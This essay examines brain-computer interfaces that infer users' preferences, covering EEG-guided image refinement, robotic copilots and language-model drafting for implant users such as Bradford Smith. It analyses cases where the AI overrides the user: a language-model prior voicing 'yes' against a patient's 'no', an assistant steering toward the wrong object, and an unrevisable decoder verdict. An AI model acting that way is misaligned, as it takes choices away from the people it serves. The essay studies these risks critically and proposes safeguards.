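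People also find it harder to hold back an answer when they are being probed. Someone filling in a questionnaire can skip a question about money and answer the rest, but a person wearing a headset may only be able to take it off. TU Berlin called it an open question whether participants could suppress the signal, and said that the next project, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), would investigate this. The foundation's summary of a project on these limits, *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, states that people cannot choose when to feel emotions or prevent a computer from detecting them. The summary gives this as a reason for ethical concern, not as an experimental result, so whether people can learn to hide a response remains unsettled.

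Some probes are too brief to notice, so the wearer cannot refuse to look at them. *Using EEG-based BCI devices to subliminally probe for private information* (2017) describes attacks in which someone takes over a consumer headset to find out, for example, which bank the wearer uses or where she lives. In its experiment, the EEG could still carry private information when images appeared for less than 13.3 milliseconds.

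### Refining images until the user seems satisfied

Zander's team called the cursor example "quite limited" in *Human computer interaction a future perspective*, and noted that the idea had yet to reach more complex settings. In their 2016 paper, Zander and colleagues speculated that the idea could be used for any process that can be divided into steps that a person finds good or bad. Image generation fits this description because a user types a prompt, looks at the result, and asks for changes until she is happy with it.

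In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used an EEG decoder in place of the user's stated verdict. They hope to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Their ten participants were healthy and had an average age of 21.5.

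Each participant judged 130 images in a session of about an hour and a half. They read a prompt for five seconds, saw it together with an image for three seconds, and then pressed a button to rate the image as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They rated it again immediately afterwards. Zhang and colleagues discarded any trial in which the two ratings disagreed, reasoning that an ambiguous opinion does not produce a clear brain response. They then kept at most 50 satisfactory and 50 unsatisfactory trials per person, so the results exclude at least 30 of each person's 130 trials.

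The best of seven decoders, LaBraM, was right 80.68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and had an AUROC of 0.88. LaBraM is a neural network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of EEG recordings. A much simpler method, which draws a boundary between the two classes, reached 77.85 per cent. Accuracy was clearly above chance for all ten participants, but Zhang and colleagues say performance is still limited without calibrating the decoder to each user.

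These figures measure how well the decoder recognises a settled opinion. Leaving out ambivalent trials makes the labels more reliable, but users will sometimes be unsure about an image, and the results do not show what the decoder would do then.

"Satisfied" also has a narrower meaning here than it might seem. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the prompts, and many set difficult requirements. One asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, so a participant could reject an image with only six ice cubes without having any view about its style. Other prompts tested more subjective qualities such as beauty, but the accuracy figure combines both kinds. As in the cursor experiment, someone other than the participant had largely decided what would count as success.

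The decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press. Zhang and colleagues chose this window to exclude brain activity from the hand movement, and they have some evidence that it worked. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press and fell as the press approached. Leaving out the electrodes over the brain's movement areas also reduced accuracy the least, while leaving out those at the front of the head reduced it the most, to 75.88 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign of judgement in the prefrontal cortex, although frowning at bad images could also have helped the decoder.

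The system counts back from a button press and is calibrated with ratings. The people it is meant for cannot press a button, and they cannot supply the ratings either, at least not in the same way. They would need another method for both, and the study did not test one.

### What raised the success rate

In the complete system, the decoder estimates the probability that the user is satisfied with an image. The system uses this estimate only as a yes or no. At 0.5 or above, it accepts the image and stops. Below 0.5, a language model that can also process images compares the image with the original prompt, identifies what is wrong and rewrites the prompt. The generator then makes a new image, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

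Zhang and colleagues tried the system with seven image generators. Five people gave the final verdicts by hand, so the success rates do not depend on the decoder marking its own work. The rates rose for every generator, including these three:

| Image generator | First images that satisfied | Final images that satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.33% | 27.62% |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.76% | 92.38% |
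| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.10% | 95.24% |

An appendix gives the success rate of the strongest generators as only around 70 to 75 per cent, which matches neither column. The larger problem is that neither the main text nor the appendix includes a comparison in which the language model refined the images without EEG, so the results don't show that the brain signal caused the improvement.

Either of the two explanations could account for most of GPT-4o's gain. If a generator satisfies the user 65 per cent of the time and the language model's changes make no difference, every new image has the same 65 per cent chance. A decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time would still raise the final success rate to about 88 per cent, just by rejecting more bad images than good ones. But the language model might have produced the whole gain if it had simply rewritten every prompt five times, in which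 case the EEG would only have let the process stop earlier.

The result for Stable Diffusion XL does show that the rewriting helped. The system makes at most six images per prompt. If each had a 3.33 per cent chance of satisfying the user, even a perfect decoder would find a good one at most about 18 per cent of the time. The reported rate was nearly 28 per cent, so the later images must have been better than the first ones, unless chance explains the difference. The decoder cannot have improved them directly, because it never indicates what is wrong with an image.

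Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement from one cycle to the next shows that the EEG was guiding the process, but a language model that corrected one fault in each cycle would produce the same pattern. They also point out that they did not retrain the language model during the experiment, but a model can improve a prompt without being retrained.

A fair test would use the same first images and the same language model in every group. In the first group, the images would go through the EEG loop. In the second, they would go through the same number of refinements, with the stopping points set at random. In the third, people would press a button when satisfied. Comparing the first two groups would show what the EEG contributes, and comparing the first with the third would show how much worse the EEG is than asking.

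### When the decoder is wrong

The 80 per cent figure looks different to the user. Suppose 65 of 100 first images satisfy the user, and the decoder classifies both good and bad images correctly 80 per cent of the time.

| | User is satisfied | User is dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System accepts the image | 52 | 7 | 59 |
| System rejects the image | 13 | 28 | 41 |

The user dislikes 7 of the 59 images that the system accepts, or about 12 per cent, and likes 13 of the 41 that it rejects, or about 32 per cent. Nearly a third of the corrections would therefore replace an image the user likes. The system also returns only the latest image, so she may lose the one she liked and end up with a worse one.

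With a higher threshold, the system would accept fewer bad images but reject more good ones. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 for everyone and included no option to abstain, so the system treats a probability of 0.51 as approval and 0.49 as disapproval. It could ask the user whenever the estimate fell between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. It could also keep rejected images on the screen so the user could return to them. With these changes, users who can answer yes or no by some slower means, such as eye movement, could decide the doubtful cases themselves and leave the rest to the decoder.

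Every image in this loop is also a probe, but someone who has typed a prompt has asked for an image and can be told that the system will read her reaction. This serves her own aim, at least as long as the system uses the reaction only to improve the picture. Zhang and colleagues say that such systems should support deliberate human decisions, not replace them. In the version they tested, however, the decoder's output ended the process, and the user could not overrule it.

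### Training a robot on recorded brain responses

Kim and colleagues applied the reward rule described above to a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. They compared three kinds of reward. The first, a sparse reward, gave points only for finishing the task and deducted points for collisions. The second, a dense reward, also gave points for staying close to an ideal path the researchers had worked out in advance. The third added the EEG-based reward to task signals such as success and collisions.

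By the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with the EEG reward, 54 per cent with the dense reward and none with the sparse one. Kim and colleagues call the first two results comparable, but a gap of 15 percentage points is large for a robot that handles someone's belongings. Results also varied widely between training runs. The decoder was usually right 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers tested it on people whose recordings they had left out of its training, a harder test that most of the shopping studies lacked.

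The EEG came from an older dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes. Kim and colleagues replayed these recordings during training, and none of the 12 saw the simulated arm. The experiment shows that a program can learn from feedback as noisy as a real EEG decoder's. But because the recordings contain no reactions to the arm's path, they cannot show that it learned anyone's preferences about how close it should come to the bottle. To test that, researchers would have to let people watch the arm while it learns and then ask them which paths they prefer.

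## Correcting and completing a user's commands

The cursor and image experiments used people's brain responses to rate what a machine had done on its own. In most BCIs for people with paralysis, the user gives the commands, and mistakes happen when the decoder misreads her brain signals or she picks the wrong option. Developers are trying to use additional brain signals to carry out commands sooner, cancel mistakes and finish movements that the user has only begun. A Nature feature from November 2025, reprinted in Scientific American, describes a command carried out early, which researchers have studied in a published paper, and a case of mistake detection, for which the only support is a company's claim.

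### Piano notes that came early

Nancy Smith played the piano until a car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down. She later joined a trial at the California Institute of Technology, where surgeons implanted electrodes in her posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to plan movements. By imagining finger movements, she could play simple tunes on a virtual piano. The decoder recognised individual finger movements and matched them to keys, so it didn't need any information about the tune. Yet Smith said the keys sometimes "just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it", as if the tune had been programmed in.

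Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, looked for an explanation with Smith and a second implant user. After a cue to shrug a shoulder or try to squeeze a hand, the participants chose when to do so. They watched a clock and reported afterwards when they had first felt the urge to move. Activity in the parietal cortex rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before that time. While a participant was waiting to move, the activity was already about halfway from its resting pattern to the boundary where a standard decoder registers a movement. It sometimes crossed that boundary before the participant felt the urge, so the decoder triggered a movement too early.

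In a second experiment, Smith decided before each trial whether to take part, without knowing which movement would be cued. She took part in 65 per cent of the 286 trials. Planning activity followed the cue in those trials, but was absent or soon faded in the others. In Caltech's *New Insights into the Neuroscience Behind Conscious Awareness of Choice*, Aflalo concludes that the signals helped to carry out Smith's choice rather than making it for her. If the same applies to the piano, a note that sounded before she felt she was pressing the key was still the result of her decision to play the tune.

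Aflalo and colleagues offer this account of the piano as speculation, and only Smith did the second experiment. The timing also depends on people's memory of when they felt an urge. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, list such after-the-fact reports among the field's problems, and instead questioned people at unpredictable moments while they typed. The head start may also depend on the brain region. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* found responses in that region that coincided with the moment people felt the intention to act.

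A device that acts early can remove the user's chance to stop. Aflalo and colleagues suggest that the brain may use its advance signals to cancel a planned movement that no longer suits the situation. A device that has already acted on those signals leaves no time to cancel, which matters much more for a payment than for a piano note. The researchers prevented the early triggering with a different decoder, a hidden Markov model, which treats brain activity as a sequence of stages and can wait for the movement stage before acting. Designers can therefore choose whether a device responds to the preparation or waits for the decision that the user feels herself make.

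### An error signal before the mistake

Synchron, a New York company, makes an implant that sits in a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, the brain region that sends commands to the muscles. Users select options on a screen by imagining moving a foot. According to Scientific American, the company's researchers can decode an error signal that occurs just before a user selects an unintended option, and slightly before she is aware of the mistake. The article describes the work as unpublished and gives no accuracy figure or number of users. No paper on the finding appears to have been published by October 2026.

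*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a preprint by Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), reports a similar signal in four people with spinal cord injuries who moved a cursor using electrodes in the motor cortex. The researchers counted any period when the cursor was getting further from its target as an error. Brain activity began to change at least 80 milliseconds before such a period. When a decoder's training data included this earlier activity, it detected errors sooner without a significant loss of accuracy.

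Gontier and colleagues point out that the signal may not come before awareness, because a participant may notice that the cursor is on a poor course while it is still getting closer to the target. Activity just before an error resembled activity during one, which fits that explanation. The errors they studied also differ from Synchron's. A cursor that strays has usually failed to follow the user's command, whereas a user who selects the wrong option may have given a command that the decoder read correctly.

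Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, says that a system that detects a mistake could anticipate the user's next move. He acknowledges that correcting mistakes automatically would mean acting on the user's behalf. Replacing a selection can also require more information than undoing it. If a menu has only "yes" and "no", an error signal after "yes" points to "no". If it has six options, the signal rules out only one, and the system needs other information, such as the user's past choices, to pick among the remaining five.

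### The arithmetic of automatic undo

Suppose a user makes 1,000 selections, 50 of which are mistakes, and an error detector with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity checks each one. It flags 40 of the 50 mistakes, but also 190 of the 950 correct selections. If the system undoes every flagged selection, the number of wrong results rises from 50 to 200, because it reverses 190 correct selections and leaves the 10 undetected mistakes in place.

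At the same sensitivity, specificity must reach about 96 per cent before half the flags are right. Automatic undo starts to save effort at roughly the same point. When the system correctly undoes a mistake, it saves the user one command, the undo, though she still has to select the option she wanted. When it wrongly undoes a correct selection, she has to repeat it, which adds one command. If each command takes the same time, each wrong flag therefore cancels the saving from one right flag.

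Real detectors have come close to this. *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues, 2018) analysed recordings from two people with implants who had selected targets on a grid and typed on a screen keyboard. The method detected 70 to 85 per cent of errors and wrongly flagged 0 to 3 per cent of correct selections. At the best end of both ranges, the 50 mistakes would fall to about 8. At the worst end, the system would undo 35 mistakes and about 29 correct selections, leaving about 44 wrong results, hardly better than doing nothing. The analysis was run after the sessions, so neither participant experienced an automatic undo.

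Automatic undo becomes harder to justify as the main decoder improves. If only 10 selections in 1,000 are mistakes, one of the less accurate detectors would undo 7 of them, but also about 30 correct selections.

### Asking for confirmation or slowing down

The system could ask the user whether she meant a flagged selection instead of undoing it. The table compares these methods for the detector with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity.

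| Method | Mistakes left | Correct selections reversed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic undo | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| Confirmation, every answer read correctly | 10 | 0 | 230 |
| Confirmation, 5% of answers misread | 12 | about 10 | 230 |

Confirmation protects the user's choices even when the system misreads some of her answers. But she has to answer 230 questions to correct about 40 mistakes, which she could have undone herself with 40 commands. The questions are worth the trouble before an action she can't take back, such as sending a message, but an undo button is enough for a mistyped letter.

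*On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* notes that a decoder can misread a brain-controlled "backspace" command like any other. Reserving an imagined movement for "undo" also uses up one of the few that a scalp EEG decoder can usually tell apart. Researchers therefore want to use automatic responses such as the error-related potential, which need no extra command. *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* describes a system that used error responses to correct itself in real time. The participants were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull, and they needed to intervene less often by hand.

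In earlier work with monkeys, researchers stopped the movement whenever they detected an error. Gontier and colleagues made a milder correction, slowing the cursor to 30 per cent of its decoded speed so that participants could still see the effect of their commands and steer back. They report that this significantly improved control, though in different ways for different participants. It also helped in a click-and-drag game for which they had not recalibrated the detector.

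A false alarm does less harm here than with automatic undo. If a detector with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity assessed each moment separately, it would slow movement in the wrong direction by 56 per cent on average and movement in the right direction by 14 per cent. The user would make faster net progress towards the target if the cursor was going the wrong way more than a fifth of the time. A user with steadier control would still reach her chosen target, but a little later.

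### Inferring the goal and sharing control

Under shared control, the action is determined jointly by the user's decoded command and an automatic assistant, which may have a camera, distance sensors or a map. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found explicit shared control in 18 papers, or 27 per cent of those it reviewed, mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. The sensors' role ranged from giving the user information to steering the device for much of the way.

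To help a user reach an object, the assistant has to work out which one she wants. Suppose a cup stands to the left of a robot hand and a phone lies to the right, and the decoder's output points towards the object she wants only 60 per cent of the time. One command to the left is weak evidence for the cup, with a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. If seven of the first ten commands point left and three point right, the ratios multiply to about 5. If both objects were equally likely at the start, the probability that she wants the cup is now about 84 per cent, provided that the decoder's errors are independent.

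The assistant can then combine its own command with the user's:

movement = (1 − a) × user command + a × assistant command

The number a runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the assistant has full control. At 0.5, noise in the user's signal has half its usual effect on the hand, and the assistant steadily pulls it towards the cup. A designer can fix a in advance or let it rise with the probability of the inferred goal.

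Suppose the user instead wants her glasses, which lie beyond the cup and are not on the assistant's list of objects. Her commands point left, so the probability of the cup rises as before. The glasses have a prior of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise their probability. When the hand passes the cup, she is still steering left at 10 centimetres per second, while the assistant steers right, back to the cup, at the same speed. Even if the decoder reads her command perfectly, the hand's movement depends on a. If a is 0.3, the hand continues left at 4 centimetres per second. At 0.5 it stops, and at 0.7 it returns to the cup at 4 centimetres per second.

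A higher threshold would not solve this, because the probability assigned to the cup can exceed any threshold below 100 per cent. The assistant needs a "none of these" option with its own prior. It should also reduce *a* when the user keeps steering against it, since ten commands in a row away from the cup are unlikely to be noise.

### The UCLA copilot experiment

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study of shared control by Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues. Four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down, wore EEG caps, and a decoder turned the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI "copilot" with a camera observed these movements, inferred what the participant was trying to do and helped them do it.

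In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks on a table to designated positions. All four participants completed both tasks significantly faster with the copilot, according to UCLA Samueli. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it.

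In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University of Elche, comments that this participant's cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot. He calls the study a preliminary proof of concept because it included only one patient and its tasks did not simulate daily life. He also says that the method reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user, which measures of speed and task completion cannot establish.

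### Finishing the task and serving the user's aim

The experimenters set the goals in both tasks. If a copilot has a short list of targets and one of them is always correct, it can raise the success rate even when it contributes much more to the movement than the user does. To measure the user's share, researchers could replace the live EEG sent to the copilot with recordings from another session. If the blocks still reached their positions about as quickly, the participant's brain signals would have contributed little.

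Outside the laboratory, people also want objects that the assistant cannot recognise. Suppose a user reaches for an object 100 times, and the assistant can recognise the object 80 of those times. Without help, she gets what she wants half the time and otherwise gives up. With help, the hand always picks something up. It picks up the right object in 76 of the 80 cases where the assistant can recognise it. In the other 20, it picks up a recognisable object nearby instead of the one she wants.

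| | Object she wanted | Different object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistant | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| With assistant | 76 | 24 | 0 |

A study that counted completed movements would report an increase from 50 to 100. She gets what she wants more often, but 24 times she gets something she didn't want, which never happened before. Her success rate for the unrecognised objects falls from 50 per cent to zero. If these are the unusual things that matter most to her, the assistant may leave her worse off despite the higher total.

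To test how well a copilot serves the user's aims, researchers would let participants choose their own goals and state them through a separate channel before each attempt. Some goals should be missing from the copilot's list, and some participants should change their minds halfway. The researchers would report attempts that picked up the wrong object separately from attempts that picked up nothing. People who can speak could take part first, because researchers can ask them what they were trying to do.

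### Trading agency for speed

Matt Angle, chief executive of the BCI company Paradromics, says AI adds a "dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. In the blending formula, this dial is a. Angle says users might hand over some control when, for example, their brain data is limited or ambiguous. But the assistant then has the least evidence of what the user wants and relies most on its prior. Turning up a because the signal is weak is reasonable if the goal is already clear, for instance when the user has just said "cup". If the weak signal leaves the goal unclear, the assistant should wait or ask.

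Users and engineers differ over how much to automate. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* discusses systems in which a detected mental state starts a fully automatic movement. These systems can outperform direct control by the user, but the paper cites research in which users preferred more control. However, an editorial titled *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which more automation significantly reduced users' workload and preserved accuracy. A user might want the arm to do all the work when she is tired but want to control it herself when she is painting, so the level of automation should be easy for her to change.

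People need to notice what the assistant is doing to use the dial well, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Users' preference for more control suggests that they can feel a fully automatic takeover, but a gentle pull on a cursor is harder to detect, especially when it goes where they were already heading. Users can also be wrong about where the help comes from. Smith noticed that notes came early, but had the mistaken impression that the software knew the tune. Angle himself asks whether people will feel that an assisted action is not theirs, or come to feel that it was what they wanted all along.

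Researchers could test this by changing *a* from trial to trial, with participants' prior agreement, and asking after each movement how much help they had received. The trials in which the assistant steered towards the wrong goal would be the most useful. If participants reported little help in those trials and accepted the result as their own, they could not be relied on to turn the assistance down when they needed to.

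## Replies drafted by a language model for people who speak through an implant

The UCLA copilot inferred where a participant wanted to move a block. Software can also infer what someone is trying to say, using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. This can save a lot of time for a person who cannot speak and has to spell out every sentence with a cursor. But a mistake can be harder to notice than a misplaced block, because the wrong sentence may still sound like something the person would say.

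### What Bradford Smith's implant reads

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company. In Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, he explains that the implant's 1,024 electrodes record from his motor cortex and that software on his laptop turns the signals into cursor movements. Signals related to his tongue worked best for moving the cursor, and clenching his jaw worked best for clicking. He says the implant does not read the words he thinks about.

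Smith can type by selecting letters with the cursor. The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?* describes a November 2025 interview in which he took 77 seconds to type a 16-word answer, or about 12 words a minute.

Smith also uses Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, in two ways. One is to draft replies on the social network X, as Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, writes in an essay for CAFE that readers on X noticed the polished wording. Smith replied that he had given Grok some text and asked it to write full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

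Grok contributes more in spoken conversation. A chat app listens to the people in the room and offers Smith several replies, and a synthetic copy of his old voice speaks the one he picks. When a friend needed a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. TechRound, citing the journalist Ashlee Vance, reports that Smith can reply within seconds, after pauses that used to last minutes.

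Smith used the implant to move a cursor and click when he told the carrot joke. Grok wrote the joke, and Smith decided to tell it. Smith says Grok works from text he has typed or from what other people say, although Farahany's essay begins by saying that it turns his thoughts into polished sentences. The difference affects consent. Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, warn that exaggerated claims about what a device reads can mislead the people who agree to use it. Such claims can also mislead listeners, who may think a drafted reply was read from Smith's brain.

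### Correcting, completing and proposing

A language model can correct decoded words, complete a sentence that the user has begun or propose what to say.

Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, uses an implant that relies on correction. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly two years of his use of it at home. While he tries to talk, electrodes record from the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words.

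*A Lost Voice Regained* describes an earlier version that generated the 100 most likely sentences and ranked them using probabilities from the neural decoder, from a model of word sequences and from a large language model. A sentence could therefore rank highly because it matched the brain signal or because it was ordinary English.

Harrell averaged 56 words a minute, more than four times the speed of Smith's typed answer. When he read sentences from a screen, the system got up to 99 per cent of the words right. At that rate, about nine in ten 11-word sentences would be entirely correct if the errors were independent. His sentences in daily life averaged about 11 words, but only 53 per cent of the 183,060 were right without correction. He corrected another 13 per cent, and rated 26 per cent mostly correct and the remaining 8 per cent incorrect. Card and colleagues found that fatigue, speaking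 speed, sentence length and topic all affected accuracy.

Some of the mistakes read quite naturally, so a listener might not notice them. Harrell rated one sentence, about someone "creating a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct". He can check the words because they appear on his screen, and NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) explains that he can correct them using brain activity or eye movements.

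Completion is familiar from phones. If a user types "Could you open the", the software might offer "window" and "door". The user has already decided to make a request, but a suggestion that is easy to select could still change what she asks for.

When a model proposes a reply, the user may contribute very little of the content. If Smith's app offered four drafts, choosing one would give no more information than answering two yes-or-no questions. Grok would supply everything else in the reply, including the facts and the tone. Smith's text for the X replies gave Grok more to work from, so those replies fall somewhere between completion and proposal.

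Neuralink has also begun to connect Grok to speech implants. Its VOICE trial tests whether the implant can turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) reports on the trial's third participant, a man with ALS named Terry. *Управління iPhone силою думки* (РБК-Україна) covers a demonstration in which a participant silently says "Hey Neuralink" and gives a command, which Grok carries out on a computer. The system also detects when he wants to speak, so he no longer has to press a button. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), these features are prototypes tested with one participant, and Neuralink has not published detailed data on their accuracy, speed or reliability.

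Errors matter more when software acts on the words. About a third of Harrell's sentences still contained an error when he finished with them. A friend who hears an odd sentence can ask what he meant, but a program that took it as a command could act on the error before anyone noticed.

### How a language model can outweigh the brain signal

In a speech implant, the language model supplies the prior. Suppose a nurse asks a patient whether she wants her usual sleeping pill. The patient tries to say "no", but she is tired and the signal is weak, so the neural evidence favours "no" by only 2 to 1. The language model has a record of earlier evenings and puts the odds of "yes" at 9 to 1. Bayes' rule combines the two:

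odds of "yes" = 9/1 × 1/2 = 4.5 to 1

The probability of "yes" is therefore about 82 per cent, so a system that picks the likelier word will say "yes" in the patient's own voice. Repeating herself may not help much. If every attempt gives equally weak, independent evidence for "no", three attempts multiply to 8 to 1, which is still less than the prior for "yes", so she would have to say "no" four times before the system chose it.

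The same system would score well in a test. Suppose the patient wants the pill on 90 evenings out of 100, and the decoder alone identifies her answer correctly two-thirds of the time.

| | Decoder alone | Decoder with language model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" understood correctly (of 90) | 60 | 90 |
| "No" understood correctly (of 10) | about 7 | 0 |
| All answers understood correctly (of 100) | about 67 | 90 |

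The language model raises accuracy from 67 to 90 per cent, but the patient can no longer refuse the pill. Overall accuracy doesn't show this failure, just as it didn't for the shopping models that nearly always predicted "no purchase", so researchers should measure accuracy on unexpected answers separately.

It would help if the system spoke only when a reply was at least 90 per cent likely to be right. A signal for "yes" raises the probability that she means "yes" to 95 per cent, so the system would say "yes". After a signal for "no", it would ask again, which would happen on about 37 evenings out of 100. The decoder would still misread about three of her ten refusals, and the system would say "yes" on those evenings.

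Harrell's implant usually provides much stronger evidence, or the system could not produce long sentences correctly. The prior has the most influence when the signal is poor and the words are unusual, as with a new name, a joke or a change of mind. Limiting the vocabulary is an extreme form of prior. According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a preprint on the earlier system, accuracy was 99.6 per cent on the first day with 50 words and 90.2 per cent on the second day with 125,000. The smaller vocabulary made guessing easier, but the user could not say any word outside it.

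Smith's chat app can have a similar effect without overriding a brain signal. If Grok assigns a much higher probability to "yes" than to "no", it may offer him four ways of saying yes. He would then have to type "no" himself, even if he can click with perfect accuracy.

### Whether drafted speech changes the speaker

Farahany argues in Scientific American that a chatbot involved in everything a person says would probably have an outsized influence on what they say. She adds that people absorb what they express into their identity, so the chatbot's design and biases would come to shape how they think.

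An experiment with ordinary typing supports part of her argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts moved towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey of their own opinions.

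This shows that suggestions can influence both what people write and the beliefs they report afterwards. It doesn't show a lasting change in anyone's identity, and the researchers had deliberately made the assistant one-sided. The effect could be stronger for someone like Smith, who would need much longer to type an alternative and may see suggestions in every conversation. It could also be weaker, since he knows Grok wrote the drafts and may learn to recognise its patterns. One user's account isn't enough to settle this, but researchers could ask implant users for their opinions before and after several months with a drafting tool, and compare their answers with those of users who type for themselves.

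Smith has said he would like a more personal language model, trained on his past writing, that answers with his opinions and style. Such a model would probably suggest fewer replies that he would never give. But it would also make it harder for him to express a change of mind. If he had opposed a policy in 50 old messages and started supporting it last week, the model would keep drafting replies that oppose it.

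A person who speaks through an implant may also find the model's influence harder to notice. *The Ethics of Thinking with Machines* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI that learns both what people decide and how they justify it. Such an AI could offer choices that its user finds easy to defend, and she might then be unable to tell whether she would have chosen differently without it. The paper presents this as a possibility, and notes that people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards even without an AI. Being able to defend a drafted reply therefore does not prove that it was what the user wanted to say.

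### The cost of speaking slowly

Refusing a model's help also limits what people can say. Spero Koulouras, a former software engineer with ALS, controls his computer with small head movements. He told The Verge that family gatherings are "torturous" because he cannot joke with people in real time, even with a stock of prerecorded phrases. Smith says his chat app is imperfect but keeps him in the conversation. If only words typed letter by letter counted as his own, Smith would often have to stay silent while other people made decisions.

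Selecting a draft is also a real choice. People choose greeting cards and approve speeches that someone else wrote, and others still hold them responsible for the message. Farahany accepts that dismissing Smith's drafted replies as not really his would take away the agency he has fought to regain.

How well a user's choice of draft reflects what she wants depends on her other options and how much time and effort they take. Suppose picking a draft takes 5 seconds and typing an answer takes 77, as in Smith's interview. If a user gives 50 replies a day, typing them all herself takes an extra hour. She might reasonably accept a draft that is nearly right about what to watch on television. If she does the same when a doctor asks about her treatment, her choice may reflect how tired she is more than what she wants.

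### Keeping the user's own answer available

One safeguard would be an on-screen warning when the language model changes the decoder's leading answer, for example from "no" to "yes". Showing the decoder's raw output would not help most people, because it is a stream of probabilities for speech sounds. For typed messages, the system could keep the user's original text beside the finished draft so that she can see what the chatbot added.

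A drafting tool should also offer opposing answers. For an invitation, it could show one acceptance and one refusal of similar length and warmth, and vary their order. Many questions don't have two opposite answers, though. If someone asks Smith what he thinks of a film, he could give any number of answers, and two extreme ones might leave out his actual view.

For that reason, the tool needs a "none of these" button, just as shared control needs such an option for when the user wants an object the assistant does not recognise. The button should be as easy to reach as the drafts. It could make the synthetic voice say "Give me a minute, I want to answer this myself", so that other people are less likely to change the subject before the user finishes typing.

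Labeling drafted text would tell other people that a model wrote it. Readers on X could guess this from Smith's polished wording, but drafted and typed replies sound the same in a synthetic voice. Labeling every sentence might lead people to take Smith less seriously, so users should decide whether to label casual conversation. In medical records and contracts, other people need to know which words the user wrote and which the user only selected.

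Medical decisions need stricter rules. Farahany worries that a chatbot might invent details about the treatment Smith wants. For such questions, a clinic could turn off proposed replies, ask the patient to type the essential words herself, and read the result back so she can confirm it in another way, such as by eye movement. This takes longer and works only for patients who still have a second way to communicate.

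## What a system reads when the person has not decided

A "none of these" button helps a user whose answer is missing from the list, but a user may not have an answer yet. A system that infers preferences can be uncertain either because it cannot tell what the person has decided or because the person has not decided.

Suppose two diners are choosing between cake and fruit, and a decoder puts the probability of cake close to 50 per cent for both. Clara has already chosen fruit, but her signal is weak. David is still undecided. More readings or better electrodes would make Clara's choice clearer, but David has not yet made a choice for them to detect.

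A decoder that can only answer "cake" or "fruit" cannot distinguish an undecided diner from a poor signal. Its two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so either case could produce an even split. To add "undecided" as a third answer, researchers would need labelled examples of indecision. The image-generator study discarded such examples when it excluded images that people had rated inconsistently.

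### Faces the participants never picked

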